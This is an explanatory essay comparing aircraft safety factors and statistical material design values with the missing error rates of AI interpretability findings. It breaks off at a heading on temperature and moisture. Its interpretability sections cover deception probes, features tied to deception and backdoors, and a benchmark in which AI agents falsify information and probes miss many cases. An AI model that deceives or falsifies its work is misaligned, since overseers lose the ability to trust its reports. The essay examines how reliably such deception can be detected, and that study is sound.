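# Safety factors in aircraft structures and the missing error rates of AI interpretability findings

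## Loads, margins, interpretability findings and the errors each can contain

In aircraft engineering, a factor of safety is a number by which designers multiply the largest load they expect a structure to meet, so that they build it stronger than that load requires. It is one of several allowances that the public authorities who approve aircraft designs require for things engineers do not know exactly. Interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained model's internal signals represent and which of its parts produce a given behaviour. People have begun to use interpretability results in arguments about whether an AI system is safe, but researchers seldom publish these results with an error rate.

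Aircraft structural engineers and AI interpretability researchers both make claims about objects too complicated to check completely. An engineer claims that a wing will carry a certain load, and a researcher claims that a signal inside a model tracks deception. Either claim can be wrong in more than one way.

### Loads and margins

Structural engineers must check whether every important part of an airplane will hold its load. They start with the limit load, the largest load they expect the airplane to meet in service, and multiply it by the factor of safety to get the ultimate load. The factor is normally 1.5, a figure that entered U.S. Air Corps requirements in 1930, according to a NASA history of the subject.

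Under the US rules for transport airplanes, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the structure may bend at limit load but must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it must hold for at least three seconds without failing. Limit load is a forecast, and commercial aircraft, the Apollo spacecraft, the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station have all occasionally exceeded it, according to a NASA presentation on structural strength.

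The margin of safety (MS) compares what a part can carry with what it has to carry:

MS = strength / required load − 1

Suppose the limit load on a bracket is 1,800 pounds. The ultimate load is then 2,700 pounds. If the bracket can carry 3,000 pounds, its margin is 3,000 / 2,700 − 1, or +0.11, so it is 11 percent stronger than required. If it can carry only 2,600 pounds, the margin is −0.04 and the bracket is too weak. A margin of zero means that the strength equals the requirement. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for people who build their own airplanes, accepts a zero margin, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Margins of Safety*, a specification for satellites, calls for a margin above zero.

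For the strength in the formula, engineers use a design value rather than the metal's average strength. A statistical rule sets this value low enough that nearly all of the material will be at least that strong.

Each margin applies to one place on one part, under one load condition, for one way of failing. A strut with plenty of strength in tension may still buckle, so it needs a separate margin for buckling. The engineer's report usually ends with a long table of parts, loads and margins. Engineers also add their own factors where they are unsure, and multiply them together. Kitplanes lists 1.33 as a typical factor for uncertainty about the loads. Applying it to the bracket raises the required load from 2,700 to about 3,590 pounds and lowers the margin from +0.11 to −0.16, so the same bracket no longer passes.

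This arithmetic is meant to give a load at which the part will not break. Finding the load at which it will break requires a test. Under US rules, an applicant may rely on structural analysis alone only for types of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable, and must otherwise run tests.

### Features, circuits and probes

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal activity. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. An interpretability finding is a claim about this activity, and most findings concern a feature, a circuit or a probe.

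A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that, on the researchers' account, stands for one concept. The best-known example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, recorded the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite it. The autoencoder's first layer turns the activity at each token into a far longer list of numbers, about 34 million in the largest version. Its second layer tries to rebuild the original activity as a weighted sum:

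activity ≈ constant + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction at the current token. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values of f, so most f values end up at zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token. One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and when mentioned in several languages. Anthropic reports that when researchers amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The evidence for the label is therefore that the feature is active when the bridge comes up and that amplifying it brings the bridge into the output.

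A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In one standard test case, the prompt contains a year and the model has to continue with a later one. To find the circuit, researchers run the model on such a prompt, then run it again with one connection carrying the value it would have had on an altered prompt. The change in the output is that connection's importance score for that prompt. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the most important connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the exact calculation needs separate runs for every connection and every prompt, so most researchers use a faster approximation. They then check the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

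A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a property such as deception. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, gives one recipe. The training set pairs instructions to be honest or to deceive with short statements of fact. The researchers cut off the end of each statement, record one layer's activity over the last five remaining tokens, and fit a classifier that separates the honest cases from the deceptive ones. The probe's score for a new message is an average over the message's tokens. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed it. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) likens such an indicator to a car's "check engine" light.

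Safety researchers want findings like these because tests of behaviour show only what a model does on the inputs the testers tried. A correct account of the internal cause might also hold for other inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability may expose the internal failure behind a bad output, which developers could then correct. It adds the condition that an experiment must be able to prove the finding wrong, and argues that many current interpretations don't meet it.

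Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying. Méloux and colleagues observe that people increasingly propose circuit methods for safety auditing and regulatory compliance, where an unreliable finding could create unjustified confidence.

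### Ways of being wrong

If an engineer reports a positive margin and the bracket breaks below ultimate load, the report was a false finding. Deciding whether a feature's label is false can be harder, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations against its description. The strong activations matched the description well, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both observations can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones, in which case the label is accurate for the strong activations but not for the rest.

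A miss is a real case that a method fails to report. For an engineer, it might be a load condition that nobody thought to check or a crack that an inspector did not see. The miss rate is the share of real cases missed, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean cases wrongly reported. Moving a detector's threshold lowers one and raises the other. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, tested a probe for falsification. With the threshold set to raise an alarm on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the episodes that contained falsification, a miss rate of about 43 percent. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent, a miss rate of about 81 percent. The probe read a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed replayed records of Gemini agents, so the figures may not carry over to a probe on the misbehaving model itself.

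Boxo and colleagues report that their probes distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90 percent accuracy at best, and did no better than chance on the smallest models. Accuracy alone does not show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms.

Most alarms can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that flags 20 percent of the deceptive ones and 1 percent of the others raises 20 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about five alarms in six are wrong. Statisticians call the expected share of false items among reported findings the false discovery rate, and it depends on how rare the real cases are.

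Coverage is the share of a model's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. A gap in coverage differs from a miss because it lies where the method did not look. The stress report has the same weakness, since a part or load condition that nobody analysed has no calculated margin. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in one layer's activity, leaving the rest of that variance and every other layer unexplained. Circuits have no agreed measure of coverage. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests that statisticians could define a "variance explained" for circuits, like the R² of a regression.

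Bias is error in a consistent direction, so repeating the work does not remove it. Structural engineers introduce it on purpose by assuming the highest loads and the weakest acceptable material and by using conservative methods, and they expect real parts to perform better than calculated. Interpretability methods have unintended biases. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the model, which changes the conditions in which the circuit's components operate. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to previously identified circuits, compared candidates of equal size, and found that the standard test can rank them wrongly. Errors of this kind are not guaranteed to be conservative.

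The last kind of error is scatter. Two samples of the same alloy break at different loads, and two runs of the same analysis can return different circuits. Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the whole search on each sample. On average, across models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared about 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either, a variation that publishing only one circuit would have hidden.

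### Estimates and bounds

A point estimate is a single best figure for an unknown quantity. A confidence bound is a limit on the true value that holds with a stated degree of confidence, given the number of trials. Suppose researchers train hidden behaviours into ten models, and an auditing method finds all ten. The point estimate of its detection rate is 100 percent. But a method that detects only 74 percent of such behaviours would still find all ten about one time in twenty. So the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true detection rate is at least 74 percent, and the miss rate at most 26 percent. If the method finds nine of the ten, the estimate is 90 percent and the lower bound drops to about 61 percent. Finding the hidden behaviours in all of 100 models would raise the lower bound to 97 percent.

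The bound accounts only for scatter, the chance variation in a limited number of trials. If the planted behaviours are easier to find than the ones that matter, the bound is too optimistic, and more trials of the same kind will not correct it.

Aircraft engineers routinely use bounds of this form, because design values for metal strength are lower confidence bounds. According to Méloux and colleagues, circuit research usually produces a point estimate, which is one circuit from one set of data with no statement of uncertainty. One exception, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), applies a statistical filter to features and states that at most 10 percent of its 129 discoveries, or about 13, are false. A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the average over many repetitions of the analysis, so one particular list could contain more than 13 false discoveries. This limit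 does not restrict how many real features the filter rejects.

Measuring an error protects people only if the result changes a decision, as when the factor for uncertain loads changed the verdict on the bracket from acceptable to too weak. Aircraft engineers do not measure every error either, and their best-known allowance, the factor of 1.5, did not come from a calculation of how wrong a stress analysis can be. Comparing the two fields therefore means asking which of these errors each one measures and how it uses the measurements.

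## The 1.5 factor between limit and ultimate load

Section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires engineers to multiply the prescribed limit loads for American transport airplanes by 1.5 unless another rule specifies something else. The wording dates from 1970 and was still in the Code in February 2026.

The factor applies to external loads, such as the air pushing up on a wing or the runway pushing up on the landing gear. Engineers multiply these loads by 1.5 and then calculate the stresses inside each part. If a rule already gives an ultimate load, they do not apply the factor.

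Suppose a transport airplane weighs 200,000 pounds and its limit manoeuvre is a 2.5 g pull-up, in which lift is 2.5 times the airplane's weight. The limit load is then 500,000 pounds of lift. Multiplying by 1.5 gives an ultimate load of 750,000 pounds, the lift in a 3.75 g pull-up. Engineers must design the wing for 3.75 g even though they don't expect anyone to fly beyond 2.5 g.

Section 25.305 (LegalFix, *Strength and deformation*) sets separate conditions for the two loads. Up to 2.5 g the wing may flex, but not in a way that interferes with safe operation or leaves harmful permanent deformation. Above 2.5 g it may bend permanently, so that the airplane needs repairs, but it must not break unless the load exceeds 3.75 g. The requirement to hold 3.75 g for three seconds does not apply to dynamic tests that simulate the actual loading. An applicant who proves ultimate strength by calculation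 must also address deformation, for instance by showing that its effects are not significant.

Real aerodynamic loads do not grow in proportion from limit to ultimate, although designers assume they do. Different parts of the airplane therefore reach 150 percent of their limit loads at different moments, and passing at ultimate load does not mean that every part has 50 percent in reserve during real flight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), an Air Force history of the subject, traces the correction of the belief that every part has this reserve to a 1954 study.

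### From 2.0 to 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s the factor of safety was nominally 2.0, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. Engineers then worked directly with ultimate loads, which differed for each type of airplane, and often defined the factor as the ratio of the ultimate load to the largest load likely in flight. They were not required to inspect an airplane for permanent bending after a hard manoeuvre.

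Flight records gave little support to the figure of 2.0. In a 1924 test, James Doolittle pulled up sharply at 162.5 miles per hour and reached 7.8 g in an airplane with an ultimate load factor of 8.5, a ratio of less than 1.1. The Air Corps then raised the ultimate load factor for pursuit airplanes to 12. In 1930 a PW-9 pursuit airplane reached 9 g, a ratio of only 1.33. But A. Epstein, an Air Corps engineer at the time, later recalled that airplanes regularly flew at two-thirds of their ultimate loads without structural trouble.

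The Air Corps' 1930 requirement applied the 1.5 factor only to the tail. Engineers calculated the tail load needed to balance the airplane across a range of flight conditions, adjusted it for speed and added 50 percent.

Muller and Schmid describe two reports from this period that drew opposite conclusions from the same PW-9 flight tests, in which the measured tail loads were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed a factor of 2.0, which meant the measured loads should have been only half the design loads, and concluded that the design loads were too low. The other assumed a factor of 1.5, which implied the two-thirds that was measured, and found no problem. It described the extra 50 percent as an allowance for imperfect materials, approximate analysis and a general lack of knowledge about loads. Muller and Schmid judge that nobody could have justified either factor statistically.

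In March 1934 the Air Corps extended the 1.5 factor to the whole airplane, and civil authorities adopted it the same year. The Navy had been using several ratios, including 2.0 against failure for the horizontal tail, but the Air Corps preferred a single number. When setting limit load, the Air Corps also chose to leave out the highest accelerations on record. Designing for them would have required an ultimate load factor of 15.75, and it considered the added weight and lost performance unwarranted.

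Lowering the factor from 2.0 to 1.5 raised the limit load permitted on existing airplanes without changing their strength. An airplane with an ultimate load factor of 12 has a limit of 6 g under the old factor and 8 g under the new one. Shanley, an engineer at the civil aviation authority in the 1930s, favoured 1.5 because it kept the permitted loads high.

Epstein later wrote that the origin of the Air Force's 1.5 factor was "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations." Zipay and colleagues compare the factor to the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, agree that engineers of the time could not support the number statistically and relied on the safe record of existing airplanes. In *Factors of Safety*, a NATO advisory group in the late 1970s still cited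 the lack of a rational basis for such factors as a reason to reconsider them. None of these accounts describes anyone choosing 1.5 by measuring how far stress calculations missed the true breaking loads.

### The aluminium story

A common explanation is that 1.5 came from the properties of aluminium. A metal's yield strength is the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, and its ultimate strength is the most stress it can take before it breaks. In 24ST, an aluminium alloy that entered use in the 1930s and is now called 2024, the ultimate strength is about 1.5 times the yield strength. A 24ST part that is just strong enough to avoid permanent deformation at limit load is therefore also just strong enough to survive ultimate load, so meeting either requirement takes about the same amount of metal.

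The dates do not fit this explanation. The Air Corps was already using 1.5 for tail loads when it began using 24ST. The earlier aluminium alloy, 17ST, had an ultimate strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a yield strength of 32,000. Muller and Schmid point out that 17ST would have given a factor of 1.7.

Zipay and colleagues add a table of strengths from a 1940 handbook, where the ratio ranges from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one form of 17ST. The table is weaker evidence than the dates, because 1025 steel, widely used in the 1920s, had a ratio of 1.53. A stronger reason to reject the story is Epstein's testimony that the Air Corps did not consider material properties when it chose the factor. He thought 24ST's ratio supported the decision but did not cause it. Shanley also doubted the reasoning on engineering grounds, because parts in compression can buckle and parts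 in tension are almost always weakest at their joints.

### The 1.4 factor for spacecraft

The 1.4 factor that NASA uses for spacecraft also began as a judgement about a particular design. Air Force engineers were studying large boosters for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned crewed spaceplane, and wanted to save weight. They chose 1.4 against failure and 1.1 against yielding, and intended the two factors to be used together. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of only 1.0.

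According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers compensated for the smaller factor by making it less likely that a spacecraft would exceed its limit load. They updated the ascent software on launch day, restricted manoeuvres during entry and checked their structural models against flight data. In 1996 a working group from all the NASA centers set the minimum factor for metal structures at 1.4 by consensus.

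Lowering the factor saves a modest amount of weight. Zipay and colleagues use a formula based on aluminium airplanes from 1930 to 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the factor of safety to the power 0.604. By this formula, going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 percent of the structural weight, and going to 1.25 saves about 10.5 percent. Muller and Schmid report an average saving of 2.5 percent for the step to 1.4, based on the 1954 study of fighters, bombers and transports.

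### Does the factor cover errors in analysis?

According to Zipay and colleagues, the factor is meant to cover accidental loads above the limit, excessive bending at those loads, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. They have real flights in mind, such as one in 1979 when a Boeing 727 rolled into a dive over Michigan and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. The plane landed with serious structural damage, and all 89 people on board survived. Other airliners have broken up in storms.

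The NASA engineers also say that the factor does not cover errors in structural analysis, poor design, manufacturing mistakes or variation in material strength. They argue that statistical design values already allow for weak material, and that no part of the 1.5 is set aside for it. They consider it luck if the extra strength saves a badly made part. They require the analysis to be correct in the first place, and note that the factor is older than computers and modern structural modelling.

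The US Air Force and Navy take nearly the opposite view for their own aircraft. According to AFLCMC's *Joint USAF/USN Methodology to Establish the Aircraft Allowable Load Limit* (2022), a bulletin from the Air Force center that manages aircraft programmes, the 1.5 accounts for differences in part dimensions, assembly and material properties between individual aircraft, as well as "the potential for insufficient methods or errors in the design analyses." Engineers use a separate factor of 0.8 for loads that nobody has yet checked in flight. The bulletin sets the loads that crews may fly to before testing is complete, and it applies only to fixed-wing military aircraft without civil certification.

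Older documents mostly favour the military view. The engineers who defended 1.5 with the PW-9 data said that one of its purposes was to allow for approximate analysis. In 1939 the chief of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering center, seriously considered lowering the factor because newer alloys had yield strengths closer to their ultimate strengths. The explanation that changed his mind appears in *Structural Reliability*, part of the military composite materials handbook MIL-HDBK-17-3F. It linked the factor to uncertainties including fatigue, "inaccuracies in stress analysis" and variations in sheet thickness, and added that the extra strength might help an airplane under shellfire.

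This weakens the NASA engineers' argument from history. The factor predates computer models, but engineers were already worried about errors in their hand calculations when they adopted and defended it. The 1939 explanation also comes from the history that Zipay and colleagues recommend as the best. Their practical argument is stronger, since an engineer who relies on the factor to cover bad analysis leaves less margin for an unexpected load.

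The bracket from the previous section shows the conflict. Its limit load is 1,800 pounds. Suppose its calculated strength equals its ultimate load of 2,700 pounds, but its true strength is 15 percent lower. It then breaks at 2,295 pounds, or about 1.28 times limit load. It will survive any load up to the limit, so the factor has covered the error. But a gust that produces 1.3 times limit load will break it, though a correctly analysed bracket would have survived.

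People within NASA have also disagreed about the factor. In 2014, Modlin and Zipay wrote that a 2012 white paper from NASA's engineering safety center contained errors and misinterpretations about it. They described plans for NASA, the Air Force, the Navy and academics to meet and settle any differences. The 2022 military bulletin shows that a difference remained.

### How much safety the factor provides

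Zipay and colleagues illustrate the effect of the factor with a simple probability calculation. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that limit load is some number n of standard deviations. They also assume that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load, with no weaker or stronger copies. The chance that a load breaks the airframe is then

P(failure) = P(Z > factor × n)

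where Z is a standard normal variable. Multiplying the standard deviations in this way also requires an average load of zero, which the engineers do not list among their assumptions.

If limit load is three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations. The table shows the results for several factors and for a strength error that the NASA engineers left out.

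| Case, with limit load at 3 standard deviations | Breaking point, in standard deviations | Chance that a load exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 in a million |
| Factor of 1.4 | 4.2 | 13 in a million |
| Factor of 1.25 | 3.75 | 88 in a million |
| Factor of 1.5, true strength 15 percent below calculated | 3.83 | 65 in a million |

Lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 makes failure about four times as likely. The assumption about limit load matters far more. If limit load is only two standard deviations, the chance of failure with a factor of 1.5 is about 1,350 in a million.

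Zipay and colleagues suggest that their result could serve as an upper bound on the chance of failure, because real structures usually have some strength to spare. It is an upper bound only if every airframe can carry its ultimate load. In the last row of the table, a 15 percent error in strength makes failure about 19 times as likely.

The military engineers did similar calculations with a range of load and strength distributions. In their examples, a 15 percent error in the strength analysis multiplies the probability of failure by roughly 10 to 100, and a 20 percent load error or overload multiplies it by roughly 30 to 300. Both together multiply it by roughly 300 to 24,000. The ranges are wide because the probability of failure depends heavily on the distributions, which engineers have to assume. AFLCMC concludes that engineers must reduce the risk from such errors through ground and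 flight tests, correcting the analysis where necessary.

In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka simulated a representative structure, including errors in predicting its response and variation in materials, loads and dimensions. With a factor of 1.5 as the only protection, the probability of failure was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Adding conservative material values and certification tests reduced it to about 1 in 10 million.

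*Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) puts the actual probability of structural failure for transport aircraft at about 1 in 100 million per flight segment. Acar, Kale and Haftka suggest that real airplanes may fail less often than the simulated ones because of cautious load requirements and backup load paths, which their model left out.

These estimates depend on the size of the analysis errors, which the researchers also had to assume. *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (2007), a later study of six safety measures, uses a uniform distribution for the errors, so every value within a chosen range is equally likely. The result therefore supports the need for other measures besides the 1.5 factor more strongly than it supports any exact figure for how much each one contributes.

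Acar, Kale and Haftka also found that certification tests help most when the safety factor is low and when most of the uncertainty comes from systematic errors rather than variation between airplanes. If a calculation overstates the strength of a wing design, every wing built to that design has the same weakness, and breaking one wing in a test can reveal it. The test reveals much less about whether another wing contains weak metal.

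## A-basis and B-basis material strengths

Engineers allow for weak metal in the design value, which is the strength they use in the margin formula. Section 25.613 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), requires them to run enough tests to set design values statistically, and it specifies how conservative those values must be.

Where a load ends up in a single member whose failure would destroy the component's structural integrity, the rule requires a design strength that the material meets with "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence". In redundant structure, where other members would safely take over the load of one that failed, the rule requires 90 percent probability with the same confidence. Engineers call the first design strength an A-basis value and the second a B-basis value.

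The lower requirement makes sense if the members' strengths are independent. If each of two members has a 10 percent chance of being weaker than its design value, the chance that both are weaker is 1 percent.

Manufacturers once had to take their A and B values from a short list of government handbooks, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved something else. A 1990 amendment replaced the list with the two probability levels and did not prescribe a statistical method. According to the FAA's *Material Strength Properties and Material Design Values* (2003), a guide to complying with the rule, the values and methods in the old metals handbook, MIL-HDBK-5, remain acceptable.

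### What the two percentages mean

*Statistical Methods* in MIL-HDBK-17-1F, the military handbook for composite materials, gives the example of a material whose strength is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 megapascals and a standard deviation of 125. Ten percent of the material is weaker than 1,000 − 1.282 × 125, or about 840 megapascals. An engineer who knew this distribution would use 840 as the B-basis value.

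In practice, engineers have to estimate both the average and the spread from a few broken specimens, so they deliberately set the B-basis value low. If they repeated the tests and the calculation many times with fresh specimens, 95 percent of the values would fall below the true 840. The other 5 percent would be too high, meaning that more than a tenth of the material would be weaker than the design value. Engineers can't tell from one set of specimens whether their value is too high.

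The 90 percent accounts for variation in the material, which remains however many specimens the engineer breaks. The 95 percent accounts for uncertainty from testing a limited number of specimens, and it lowers the strength value less as that number grows.

### The calculation

For strengths that follow a normal distribution, the formula is

design value = mean − k × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the specimens. The multiplier k depends on the number of specimens, the share of the material that must be stronger than the design value, and the required confidence.

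Suppose an engineer breaks 30 coupons (small standard test pieces) of an aluminium alloy and finds a mean strength of 70 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch) with a standard deviation of 2 ksi. The tables in MIL-HDBK-17-1F give k = 1.778 for B-basis and 3.064 for A-basis. The B-basis value is 70 − 1.778 × 2, or 66.4 ksi, and the A-basis value is 70 − 3.064 × 2, or 63.9 ksi.

If the engineer had broken only 10 coupons and found the same mean and standard deviation, the B-basis value would drop to 65.3 ksi and the A-basis value to 62.0 ksi.

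| Coupons, all with mean 70 ksi and standard deviation 2 ksi | k for B-basis | B-basis value (ksi) | k for A-basis | A-basis value (ksi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.408 | 63.2 | 5.741 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 2.355 | 65.3 | 3.981 | 62.0 |
| 30 | 1.778 | 66.4 | 3.064 | 63.9 |
| 100 | 1.527 | 66.9 | 2.684 | 64.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.282 | 67.4 | 2.326 | 65.3 |

The bottom row shows the allowance for scatter in the metal alone. The rows above it include a further reduction for limited testing, which lowers the A-basis value by 3.3 ksi with 10 coupons and by 1.5 ksi with 30.

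The number of coupons tested can decide whether a part passes, even when the alloy is the same. Suppose a single tension member has to carry a stress of 63 ksi at ultimate load. Its margin is 63.9 / 63 − 1, or about +0.01, with 30 coupons, but −0.02 with 10. In the second case, the designer has to add about 2 percent more metal or pay for more tests.

*A Margin Based Approach to Determining Sample Sizes via Tolerance Bounds* (Newcomer and Freeland, 2013) describes this problem for components of the US nuclear stockpile, where there may be few units to test. A component can have a real margin that engineers cannot demonstrate because their uncertainty is larger than the margin. When engineers know nothing beforehand about how a property varies, the paper recommends starting with at least 30 units.

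### Where k comes from

A reader can check the published values of k with a simple approximation:

k ≈ z + 1.645 × √(1/n + k² / (2(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of specimens, and z is the multiplier for unlimited data, 1.282 for B-basis or 2.326 for A-basis. The figure 1.645 provides the 95 percent confidence, because 5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The term 1/n allows for error in the estimated mean, and the other term allows for error in the estimated standard deviation. Since k appears on both sides, one starts with a guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with each new value until k stops changing.

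For 30 coupons this gives 1.77 and 3.05, compared with 1.778 and 3.064 in the table. For 10 coupons it gives 2.32 and 3.94, compared with 2.355 and 3.981. The approximation is slightly low because it treats the error in the design value as normally distributed. Young (2010), in *tolerance*, a description of software for such calculations, notes that an exact k exists for this one-sided normal case but that many other cases have only approximations.

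For an A-basis value from 30 coupons, more than 80 percent of the quantity under the square root in the formula comes from the standard deviation. With a sample this small, the engineer knows the average strength fairly well but has a much poorer estimate of how much individual pieces vary from it.

A very small sample can give a design value that looks far too low. One set of five composite specimens in the handbook broke at 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 ksi. Their B-basis value is 195 ksi, more than 30 ksi below the weakest specimen. The handbook calculates that another five specimens of the same material could plausibly give a B-basis value anywhere from 180 to 220 ksi. It advises against treating a value from so few specimens as a material constant, and suggests testing about three times as many specimens for an A-basis value as for a B-basis value of similar stability.

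### The weakest of 29 specimens

The formula assumes that strengths follow a normal distribution, and this assumption matters most for the A-basis value. If an engineer breaks 30 coupons, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one comes from the weakest 1 percent of the material. The engineer is therefore usually extending the fitted curve below the strength of the weakest coupon tested.

Engineers who follow MIL-HDBK-17-1F first check which distribution fits their data. They try the Weibull distribution, which has theoretical support for brittle materials such as composite fibres, then the normal, then the lognormal. If none fits, they use a method that assumes no particular distribution.

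The simplest such method takes the weakest specimen as the design value. Call the strength that 90 percent of the material exceeds the 10th percentile. Each specimen has a 0.9 chance of being stronger than this. If the specimens are independent, the chance that all n of them are stronger is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.9ⁿ. The weakest specimen is too high to serve as a B-basis value only when this happens, so the engineer needs enough specimens to make it happen less than 5 percent of the time:

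0.9²⁸ = 0.052, which is slightly too likely

0.9²⁹ = 0.047, which is acceptable

The weakest of 29 specimens is a B-basis value. For A-basis, the engineer needs 299 specimens, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. With more specimens, the engineer can use a higher-ranked one, such as the second weakest of 46 for B-basis or of 473 for A-basis.

The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) describes the reverse of this method, for cases where high measurements are the danger. The tester sorts the results and uses the largest, or one near it, as an upper bound. Here too, even the largest result may not give the desired confidence if the sample is small.

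Dropping the assumption about shape tends to lower the design value. In 30 coupons from a normal population with mean 70 ksi and standard deviation 2 ksi, the weakest averages about 65.9 ksi, compared with the 66.4 ksi that the formula gives. The method also bases the design value on a single specimen, so an engineer could raise it considerably by throwing out a low result. The handbook advises investigating any outlier and keeping it in the data if nobody can find a cause. In one of its examples, the outlier was a strength of 144.4 entered as 1,444.

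For fewer than 29 specimens, engineers can use a compromise called the Hanson–Koopmans method. It combines the strength of the weakest specimen with that of a stronger one, and it makes an assumption about the general form of the distribution without requiring a specific one. Kloppenborg (2021), in *Extended Hanson-Koopmans*, tested the method by simulating samples from populations whose true 10th percentile he knew and counting how often the calculated value fell below it. He drew 10,000 samples at each of 11 sample sizes between 10 and 28. With normally distributed strengths and the factors published in the composites handbook CMH-17, the value was below the true percentile 98 percent of the time for samples of 10, and 95.2 percent of the time for samples of 28. With Weibull strengths, the figures ranged from 95.0 to 96.5 percent. To within the precision of the simulation, the method therefore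 met the 95 percent confidence level required for a B-basis value.

### Specimens from the same batch

All of this arithmetic assumes independent specimens, and specimens from one batch of material are not independent. Composites often differ noticeably from batch to batch, because the raw materials and the processing vary. Each measured strength is then a sum of three parts:

strength = overall mean + batch shift + specimen scatter

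All specimens in a batch share the same batch shift, so an engineer who breaks 29 specimens from a strong batch learns a lot about that batch but little about the next one. If the material within each batch were perfectly uniform, the 29 specimens would amount to one measurement repeated 29 times, and the chance that the weakest lies below the 10th percentile would be 10 percent instead of 95 percent.

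The same problem weakens the case for using B-basis values in redundant structure. Two parallel members cut from the same weak batch may both be weak, so the chance of that is higher than the 1 percent it would be if their strengths were independent.

A measure called the correlation, written ρ, describes how alike specimens from one batch are. It is 0 if batches do not differ and 1 if all the variation is between batches. The handbook has a rule for planning tests. If an engineer would need n independent specimens, and plans to take J specimens from each batch, the number actually needed is about

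(ρJ + 1 − ρ) × n

Rearranged, the rule gives the effective sample size, the number of independent specimens to which a test programme is equivalent. The handbook treats ρ = 1/2 as adequate for most planning. With that value, 30 coupons in six batches of five are equivalent to about 10 independent coupons, and 30 from a single batch are equivalent to about two.

CMH-17, the source of the factors in Kloppenborg's simulation, is the successor to the military handbook. In the military edition, engineers first use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the batches differ. If they find no significant difference, they may pool the specimens into one sample. In one example, ten batches of three specimens gave a test statistic of 1.24, below the critical value of 1.37, so the engineers could pool all 30. With only three specimens per batch, though, the test can miss moderate differences, and pooling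 batches that do differ makes the design value too high.

If the batches differ, the engineer estimates the variation between and within them and chooses a larger k. The more the batches differ, the further k rises from the value for the number of coupons towards the value for the number of batches. The table shows both values for 30 coupons, assuming the estimated standard deviation stays at 2 ksi.

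| Arrangement of 30 coupons | Equivalent independent coupons, if ρ = 1/2 | B-basis value if batches do not differ (ksi) | B-basis value if nearly all variation is between batches (ksi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 batches of 2 | 20 | 66.4 | 65.9 |
| 6 batches of 5 | 10 | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| 3 batches of 10 | 5.5 | 66.4 | 57.7 |

Spreading the coupons over more batches is usually better statistically, but a new batch costs much more than a few extra coupons from an old one. The calculation needs at least three batches. An engineer who has only two batches, and finds that they differ, has to get more or temporarily use the lower of the two batches' calculated values.

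### Temperature and moisture

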